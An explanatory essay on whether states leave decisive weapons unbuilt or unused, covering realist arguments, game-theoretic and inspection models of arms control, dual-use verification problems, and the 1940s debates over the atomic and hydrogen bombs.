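# Whether militaries and governments can be expected to leave decisive weapons unbuilt or unused

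## What does it mean to leave a decisive weapon unbuilt or unused?

A decisive weapon is one that people expect to settle a war or rivalry in favour of the state that alone has it, or has it first. The hydrogen bomb is the standard example. Germany hoped in 1915 that poison gas would be decisive, and some writers now expect very advanced artificial intelligence to be. Restraint means not developing, not deploying or not using a weapon when a state could have done so. Arms control is a narrower term for an agreement, written or tacit, that limits the development, possession or use of weapons.

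Many officials and scholars doubt that states will ever leave a decisive weapon unbuilt or unused, because they think no state can risk letting a rival get it first. Others point to the many weapons that states have abandoned, or built but never fired. A third group thinks it depends on the weapon.

### The pessimists' argument

Few pessimists write their argument out in full. Put together from their writings, it runs as follows.

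1. No authority stands above states to protect them or to enforce their agreements. (This describes the setting that gives states their motives.)
2. No state can tolerate a decisive weapon in the hands of a rival alone. (Motive.)
3. No state can be sure of catching a rival that cheats on a ban. (Information.)
4. Past attempts to prevent such weapons failed. (History.)
5. Therefore states will build decisive weapons, and will use them. (Conclusion.)

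The opening premise comes from political realism, the school that sees international politics as a contest among self-interested states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, realists hold that without a common authority, each state must look after its own survival. They trace this idea to Hobbes and to Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Mearsheimer (2026) writes in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, as quoted in India's World, "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

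Anarchy alone does not lead to that conclusion, as Mearsheimer concedes. In an interview for *Conversations in International Relations*, he disagrees with Kenneth Waltz, who derived competition from anarchy and the wish to survive. Mearsheimer thinks the derivation fails unless states can also never be certain of one another's intentions. A good part of what looks like a premise about motives is therefore a premise about information. The same uncertainty contributes to the security dilemma, in which one state's preparations for its own defence make others less safe, so they arm too. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) finds that great powers are always in this situation and that it almost always makes them compete.

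American officials stated the premise about rivals most plainly in the autumn of 1949, weeks after President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense that Soviet possession of a hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable", and that an American decision not to develop the weapon would not stop others from developing it. Two days later Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, sent Truman a case for building it. In the memorandum attached to his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) put the bomb's chance of working at better than even and judged it within Soviet competence. He guessed that development took about two years, so a Soviet project might be well along, and renouncing the bomb could easily leave the Soviet Union as its only owner. Neither the Joint Chiefs nor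 Strauss reported any knowledge of an actual Soviet hydrogen bomb project in these documents, and both argued instead from what the Soviet Union could do.

Pessimists about arms control can point to real cases of cheating. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, cites a long series of Soviet and Russian violations, including the breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that led the United States to leave it. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which opposed nuclear weapons, argued that even an honest peacetime ban on hydrogen bombs would lapse once war began. Both sides would start making them, because a side that did so alone "would inevitably be victorious". The manifesto still supported a ban as a first step that would ease the fear of surprise attack.

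The historical premise relies heavily on the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers tend to treat its failure as a warning, although the great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race at the time. The strategist Colin Gray stated the premise more generally, arguing that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. Bauer calls this the arms control paradox. Gray's claim is conditional. As the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) restates it, arms control must fail where political relations are hostile. This leaves open what happens when relations improve.

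Even the conditional claim is too strong if "fail" means that enemies never sign. The United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly signed arms treaties during the Cold War. Trachtenberg replies that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to strike American forces came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which was meant to make such a build-up pointless. *The Purposes of Arms Control* gives Trachtenberg's doubt some support, because it argues that states often negotiate limits to gain an advantage. A signature is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and the historical dispute is mostly about what the treaties changed.

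The argument's last step, "and will use them", is its weakest. Even if all four premises hold, they give a state reasons to build a decisive weapon but no reason to fire it. The Joint Chiefs' own list of uses for a hydrogen bomb put first that it might deter war. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make the act not worth doing, and a weapon can serve that purpose for decades without being fired. In Mearsheimer's own history, the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely throughout the Cold War but never fought each other directly. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the owner would gain more than it lost by using the weapon, after counting whatever the other side did in return.

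### From research to use

States can limit a weapon at any stage of its life, not only when they build or use it. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre make this point in their study *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a century and a half of arms agreements.

- Research finds out whether a weapon is possible, as scientists at Los Alamos began to do for the hydrogen bomb during the Second World War.
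- Development turns the idea into a working weapon, a point that Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, never reached.
- Deployment puts the weapon into the hands of the forces, and here the two superpowers held back with neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation.
- Use in war is the stage at which Britain and Germany at first showed restraint in the Second World War, when both had bombers and both spared cities.
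- Spread carries the weapon to further states, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement, tries to slow it by limiting missile exports.

Restraint at one stage is a poor guide to restraint at the next. Britain and Germany built their bomber fleets without holding back, and their restraint in using them ended within a year of the outbreak of war. In August 1940, as Lamberth and Scharre recount, German crews strayed off target and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. By contrast, states have built enormous nuclear arsenals but have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

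In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) used statistical models to analyse separately which states start a nuclear weapons programme and which acquire weapons. They found that security fears help to explain both, technological capability helps to explain which states start, and economic capacity and domestic politics help to explain which finish. A forecast that treats acquiring the bomb as a single decision will therefore be wrong about at least one of these stages.

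### Why a state holds back

Restraint can come about in four ways. A state may choose it on its own, as Germany did when it recalled its sawback bayonet in the First World War. Rivals may hold back tacitly, each watching the other, as the superpowers did when they limited their deployment of anti-satellite weapons. States may also sign a treaty. A protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the ban has held so far. Finally, a stronger power may impose restraint by force, as Rome did when it disarmed Carthage. The Treaty of Versailles's limits on the German military after 1918 also count as imposed restraint, even though they were written into a treaty, because the victors dictated them.

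Any of these may have one of three motives. The state may think the weapon is not worth having, fear retaliation, or think that using the weapon is wrong. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi took this last view of the hydrogen bomb in 1949, calling it a weapon whose practical effect is "almost one of genocide" in a passage reproduced by the Nuclear Museum. Once a whole society or the world at large shares such a belief, it becomes a taboo, which holds even where using the weapon would be advantageous.

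The form of an agreement does not show why states keep it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned poison gas in war, reads like a moral commitment, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying it that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. This is reciprocity, or keeping to a limit only as long as the other side does. Lamberth and Scharre think reciprocity matters far more than legal status, relying on a study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always brought violations by the other, and that restraint by one side alone was rare. Taboo is much harder to demonstrate, because a clear case would need a state that held back even though it stood to gain from using the weapon and had no retaliation to fear, and such cases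 are scarce.

The motive for leaving a weapon unbuilt or unused affects how far the case applies to other weapons. Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness" (its cruelty, its indiscriminate effects or the instability it causes). They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. States have largely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible. If low military value fully explains why states give up weapons, a long list of abandoned weapons is poor evidence about decisive ones, which are valuable by definition.

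Reciprocity also requires each side to know what the other is doing. Parties to an agreement verify each other's compliance through satellites, reports and inspections. The treaties on chemical weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons provide for inspections, while the first Soviet-American missile treaties relied on each side's own intelligence. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, describe a transparency-security trade-off that makes verification difficult, because an inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. Negotiators have sometimes avoided this problem by limiting what is easy to see. Several Cold War treaties banned or capped whole classes of missile because nobody could readily check which missiles carried nuclear warheads.

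Checking that a weapon has been left unbuilt is harder still when the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A chemical industry that makes fertiliser can also make poison gas. The treaties of 1868 to 1936 tried to limit particular weapons or ways of using them but did not restrict chemistry or the internal combustion engine, so states could always use their civilian industries to make the weapons again.

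### "Decisive" is a forecast

Officials have to judge whether a weapon is decisive before anyone has it, and they disagree. In a 1949 letter published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, a supporter of the hydrogen bomb accused opponents of inconsistency for calling the weapon unique while doubting its military worth. The following year *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, predicted that a Soviet lead would greatly increase the risk of an attack or of heavy pressure on the free world. It said an American lead would let Washington press Moscow harder "for the time being". The United States tested a hydrogen bomb first, in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own within three years. The American lead did not prove decisive, and nobody can know whether a longer one would have.

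Earlier forecasts were no more accurate. Nobody knew before 1914 how effective gas would be on a battlefield, and the chlorine that Germany released at Ypres in 1915 did not win the war. Governments also misjudged how new weapons would work in practice. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade the bombing of "undefended" cities, on the assumption that defences against aircraft would be of some use. Maritime law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which exposed the submarine to attack by even a lightly armed ship.

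A mistaken forecast can still start a race or a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the claim that advanced AI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to prevail in every form of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the country would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. But a rival that believed it was possible might attack to prevent it. A rival needs less reassurance to refrain from attacking if it is unsure whether the advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain it, or whether the United States would use it to destroy other states.

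### Which cases count

Not building a weapon counts as restraint only if the state could have had the weapon and had some reason to want it. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes a wider range of cases. Its list of delayed technologies includes the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, so the delay involved no decision. The "death dust" radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union considered and dropped meet the conditions for restraint much more easily.

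AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition, including only cases in which an actor gave up something valuable because it would harm others. This definition isolates moral restraint, but it excludes all cases in which states held back out of fear, which may be their most common reason.

Both parts of the test come from research on nuclear proliferation. Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to get the bomb. A state is willing only if it faces a grave threat and has no reliable ally. It has the opportunity, as their book *Nuclear Politics* explains, only if its own strength or an ally's protection can deter a preventive attack. If wanting a weapon were defined this strictly, hardly any nuclear case would count as restraint, because nearly every state without the bomb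 would have either not wanted it or been unable to get it. "Some reason to want it" is a deliberately lower bar, which includes states whose fear is real but tolerable and states that only half trust their ally.

Hindsight makes the test hard to apply. Maas warns that when a state abandons a weapon, later observers tend to conclude that it could never have worked, and unbuilt weapons leave few records to correct them. The test depends on what officials believed when they made the decision, even if they were wrong.

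## Why do rivals build weapons that leave both worse off?

Pessimists expect rivals to build a decisive weapon even when both would prefer that neither had it. A simple game shows how this can happen. Two states each decide whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is the payoff for the state whose choices are listed on the left.

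| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Arm | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple model of two rival states, each scores one point more by arming, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival arms. Both therefore arm and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if neither armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises not to arm do not help, because each state would do better by breaking its own.

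These payoffs describe states that would like to dominate each other. The security dilemma can be modeled as a game between states that only want to be safe, so that arming alone is worth 2.5 rather than 4. Each state then does best to hold back if the other does, and they could settle at 3 each. But a state that holds back while its rival arms still gets only 1, so arming has the higher expected payoff if it thinks the chance of its rival arming is above one in three. The rival can reason in the same way, so suspicion on one side gives the other a reason to arm.

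Repeating the first game can make restraint the better choice. Suppose each state holds back as long as the other does and arms permanently after a breach, the harshest form of reciprocity. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while a state that keeps to the arrangement gets 3 every round. δ (delta) is how much a state values the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least 0.5. If the rival needs two rounds to notice a breach, δ must be at least 0.71.

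No value of δ is high enough to sustain restraint when the weapon is decisive. The state that gets it first receives 4 in every round from then on, because its rival can no longer punish it. Repeated play can therefore sustain a limit on a decisive weapon only if the rival discovers the project before it is finished.

### Competition over the long run

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues more broadly that military and economic competition keeps technological development on a fairly narrow path. A society that rejects a technology that makes others stronger or richer tends to be overtaken or to adopt it eventually. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that countries adopt foreign inventions to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed adoption when competition between states is stronger.

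Dafoe limits the claim by scale. Competition may leave little room for choice over centuries and across many societies, but people and institutions may decide a great deal over a decade or within one government. The claim therefore cannot be used to predict whether two particular rivals will build a particular bomb in the next twenty years. It also gives no reason to expect states to keep a weapon that does them more harm than good, or to fire one that would provoke ruinous retaliation.

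### A model of arms deals

Even hostile states have a reason to avoid an arms race. If both can foresee roughly how it will end, they could agree on that outcome now and save the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of everything the world produced. The usual explanation for the lack of such deals is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect its weapons. Their model is meant to explain why states so often refuse these inspections.

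In the model, two states disagree over a set of issues. One of them may arm, and the other monitors it. Each round goes as follows.

1. The monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly step, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A costly step ends the game in conflict.
2. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
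3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in new arms.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, since a newly armed state gains bargaining power by showing its strength.
5. If the investment fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if the arming state is open. There are no false alarms.

Each state knows what the other wants and how both would fare in a war. The only thing it can't see is whether the other has decided to invest in weapons. Mearsheimer attributes competition to uncertainty about intentions, whereas the states here know that their interests conflict and may still be able to reach a deal.

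Without a deal, the arming state invests in arms, and its rival either tolerates this, arms in response, or goes to war. The arming state also keeps inspectors out, even though its rival already expects it to arm. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that it does this to protect its other military secrets, which would matter in a war.

Under a deal, the monitoring state makes more generous offers for as long as it detects no arming. A deal without inspections is possible if, and only if,

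δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

where

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one;
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one round of investment produces the new arms;
- τ (tau) is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the surplus, meaning how much better off the two states are in total with a deal than without one;
- k is the cost of one round of investment;
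- W is what having the new arms is worth to the arming state;
- V is what the arming state can expect if its rival catches it and the deal collapses.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from one round of secret investment minus its cost. The left-hand side is the deterrent. The monitoring state can offer a reward of at most S for compliance. A state that cheats loses that reward if its project succeeds, because success reveals the project, or if the project fails and the monitoring state detects it.

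Take δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05 and S = 1. If the prize for cheating, W−V, is 4, the temptation is 0.31. The left-hand side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so a deal needs a detection chance of about 27% per round. A prize of 8 raises the required chance to about 72%. At 11, even certain detection is not enough. (Holding S at 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but in the full model a larger prize would usually change the surplus as well.)

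Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is arming, even when the weapon is decisive and one side could build it quickly. One might infer from the numbers above that states could never limit such a weapon, because its prize is enormous. But with perfect monitoring, a state whose rival breaks the deal is no worse off than if it had never signed, because it sees the breach at once and can respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Until then, both states have saved the cost of the race.

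This result depends on each round being short, so that a project is unlikely to succeed before the rival looks again. Suppose the prize is 11, but each round is a tenth as long, with λ at 1%, k at 0.005 and δ at about 0.99. The required detection chance is then only about 10% per round, because the monitoring state gets many chances to catch the project. The deal would still fail if a state could finish the weapon between one look and the next.

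### The transparency-security trade-off

In practice, inspections also expose military weaknesses. In the model, greater openness improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war. With enough openness, that state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal, so it cannot credibly promise to comply.

A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the arming state is no longer safe. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that state can safely allow, no level of inspection can meet both conditions. Coe and Vaynman also analyze a version in which both states can arm, and find that a severe trade-off on either side is enough to rule out a deal that restrains both.

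The severity of this problem depends partly on the weapon. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large, few and slow. Coe and Vaynman contrast them with building a bomb from that material, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases and disguise as tests of conventional explosives. A ban on building bombs would therefore need far more intrusive inspections than a ban on making the material. The severity also depends on what else a state keeps at the same sites, so a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants has less to lose from inspections than a secretive one.

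A neutral inspector could in principle report whether a state was complying and reveal nothing else. Both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that neither side had planted spies on the team.

### The evidence from arms talks

Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) capped the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections, which were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Land and air forces were much harder to watch because a country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and airliners into bombers.

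Inspectors could have checked such limits, as Allied teams had done in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to allow inspectors on its own territory because its military stocks had run dangerously low. According to cabinet papers that Coe and Vaynman quote, ministers feared that France would see this and stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The case only partly fits the model, in which the danger is a rival that exploits what it learns, because Britain was also worried about losing an ally's confidence.

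The Cold War is a closer comparison. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked the inspections too, because they might have revealed American warhead designs. In 1972 the two countries signed the SALT I agreements on long-range missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which by then could count Soviet launchers reliably. The satellites could not count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead.

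Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. That might have been enough to defeat the proposal even if satellites played no part.

The talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty are better evidence, because the missiles stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night and escape detection by satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections at any time and in any place. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened irrelevant plants, such as breakfast cereal factories, to inspection. The Soviet Union refused, and Americans began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The CIA even recommended no inspections at all.

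In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators narrowed the inspections. A Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages, so American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could identify a banned missile while learning little about the permitted one. The treaty, signed in December 1987, let each side monitor one of the other's production sites and make several kinds of short visits. After a set period the inspections would end, and each side would rely on its own intelligence.

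The scanner explains only part of the change. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were exaggerating the risk. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but the politicians outvoted him. The severity of the trade-off thus depended partly on who judged it, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government thought it less severe than its predecessors had.

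In Iraq, weapons inspections risked exposing secrets that Saddam Hussein's own survival depended on. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They had good reason to be thorough, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But the United States was also supporting plots against Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. The presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would also have shown a potential assassin where to find him.

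Most of the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places, and in captured recordings Saddam's officials discuss the danger to the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. Debs and Monteiro argue that inspections could not have settled the matter, because inspectors cannot prove that something does not exist. Coe and Vaynman reply that the American-led survey group did search Iraq thoroughly after the invasion, at modest cost. Their conclusion also depends on the United States having invaded mainly because of the weapons. If it wanted to remove Saddam in any case, no inspection arrangement would have prevented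 the war.

### Which technologies states can limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to predict which weapons make Coe and Vaynman's trade-off worst. Almost every military technology is related to some civilian technology, so Vaynman and Volpe ask two questions about each weapon.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert the civilian version. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart.

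Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear technology has a few important uses, usually at isolated sites, while aircraft have hundreds of uses at thousands of sites. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are more likely to come across other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these questions to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They counted some more than once because their character changed over time, which brings the total to 29 cases.

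| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a deal. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Deals rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Deals need intrusive inspections or narrow bans. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The "dead zone". |

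In the dead zone, inspections close enough to verify an agreement would also reveal too much. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that destroy satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

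The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement in the dead zone. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme after signing it. Drones also fall in the dead zone, which suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. For such technologies, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do rather than what they own. These limits would not require factory inspections, but a breach would come to light only after the harm was done.

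The two theories explain SALT I differently. Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe note that in the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, so even a clear photograph did little to distinguish them. By 1971, missiles sat in silos and space rockets stood on large open pads, and American intelligence could tell them apart. The explanations are compatible, since a satellite that can count silos is useful only if the missiles are in silos. But SALT I cannot show which change mattered more.

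### How far the evidence goes

Coe and Vaynman chose their three settings because they differ in period, weapons and governments. This is a reasonable way to test whether an idea applies in different circumstances, but it cannot show how often the trade-off prevents a deal. They note that the arms races in these settings account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries. That figure does not show what share of the races the trade-off caused.

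The reasoning also risks being circular, because historians usually judge how severe a trade-off was from what negotiators said about it. Governments that dislike a treaty for other reasons have a motive to blame the risk of spying. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it did not want, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

Vaynman and Volpe avoid hand-picking cases by studying every technology that meets their definition. They leave out components and general technologies such as semiconductors and electricity, even though they show in their appendix that most of these would have fallen into the dead zone and made their results look stronger. Other choices are more open to question. They judged each technology "high" or "low" themselves, and the least troublesome category contains only two cases. They also count limits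 that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as those of Versailles, alongside voluntary agreements, and concede that the imbalance of power may explain the imposed limits better than technology does.

Both studies are also mainly about agreements, but states can show restraint without them. The superpowers never agreed to ban anti-satellite weapons, yet they tacitly limited how many they deployed. States can hold back from using a technology, or from building much of it, even when it falls in the dead zone for treaties.

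Coe and Vaynman assume that the arming state would arm if there were no deal, and call the alternative uninteresting for their purposes. This excludes an even more important kind of restraint, in which a state holds back on its own. In the earlier example, it would do so if the prize were worth less than about 0.56, because investing would not be worthwhile. A state might also put a low value on having a weapon if it thought the weapon was wrong or feared the reaction to it. The model can represent such a state with a lower W, but it does not explain why anyone would come to think that way. It therefore explains why rivals who want a weapon rarely agree to forgo it, but is little help in estimating how many states want it.

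### Politics at home

Governments also have to get agreements past their domestic critics. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines how leaders' views on foreign policy affect their ability to win ratification, and whether hawks win it more easily than doves. Coe and Vaynman treat such disputes as a consequence of the trade-off. Hawks and doves disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspections were harmless, a government could accept as many as its hawks demanded. That would satisfy hawks who distrust the monitoring, but not those who want the weapon.

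The model also doesn't explain timing well, because the same rivals with the same weapons can reach a deal in one year and not in another. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) tries to explain the timing by political volatility, meaning upheavals such as a change of leader or public unrest that might alter a country's foreign policy. The book combines case studies with a new dataset of arms control agreements. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states.

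Vaynman argues that upheaval makes agreements more likely because it makes states less sure how their rivals will behave. A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat will not bother to negotiate. If a new leader lowers that to 50%, a deal with strict inspections becomes worth trying. Vaynman calls this path "risking". States that already trust each other react to upheaval by "hedging", which means putting an informal understanding in writing and adding light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. A state can take either path without knowing that its rival has become friendlier.

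The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal for signs of what the United States might do. The two countries signed the treaty within three months.

Vaynman's claim is about averages, and some agreements come about in quiet times. It is also about how agreements begin rather than how long they last. Upheaval can also end agreements. Political change in Germany and Japan broke the interwar naval limits in the mid-1930s, although warships were no harder to count than before.

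## What happened when scientists and officials proposed not building the bomb?

Until 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, so it was better placed than any rival to hold back. Between 1944 and 1950, people with access to its leaders made three kinds of proposal. Some opposed using the bomb on Japan, at least without warning. Others wanted an international body to own atomic energy. In 1949, a committee of the government's scientists advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities, failed to win Soviet agreement to international control, and built the hydrogen bomb.

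### Why the work outlived the fear of a German bomb

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and fear of a German bomb drove the early British and American work. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs might fall on the United States the following year. He had seen no intelligence on the German effort and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew, much as the Joint Chiefs would reason about the Soviet Union in 1949. But Germany decided at about this time not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale.

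The fear of a German bomb faded slowly, because nobody could prove that Germany had no bomb project. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who led the American bomb effort, the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not treat this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who was searching captured German laboratories, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in time.

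Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, resigned. He was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains that he had joined to deter Hitler and saw no purpose in staying once the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He had also heard Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. The reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was that they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The laboratory's intelligence chief made Rotblat keep his reasons to himself, so his departure could not start a debate.

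The end of the German threat removed some scientists' reason for building the bomb, including Rotblat's, but not the government's. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that the aim throughout was to be first to produce the weapon "and use it", and that he never heard a responsible official suggest otherwise. His article should be read with some caution, because officials commissioned it to quiet critics of the bombing and Groves helped edit it, according to History News Network. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, recalled much the same in 1954. He said that "we always assumed" the bombs would be used if needed, as quoted in the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*.

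### The objections of 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, proposed revealing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) based its case mainly on the coming arms race. It argued that if international control was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. Otherwise, any early display of the bomb would start the race sooner, and the United States would do better to keep quiet and extend its lead. The scientists expected other nations to overcome the American head start in three or four years.

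That forecast was accurate. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. This does not show that a demonstration would have prevented the race, because Soviet spies had penetrated the project during the war, and Soviet leaders knew before Hiroshima that the Americans were secretly building a bomb.

Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, petitioned the president in July. In Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibility of using it, but they accepted that he might be forced to.

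A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month shows how few wanted the bomb withheld altogether. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these votes:

| Course of action | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States before Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender | 26% |
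| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 2% |

Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* mentions a manipulated figure of 87% in favour of some military use. The poll's top three rows add up to 87%, so the figure apparently includes everyone who wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender first. Groves held the petition and the poll until 1 August and then had them filed, and Truman never saw either.

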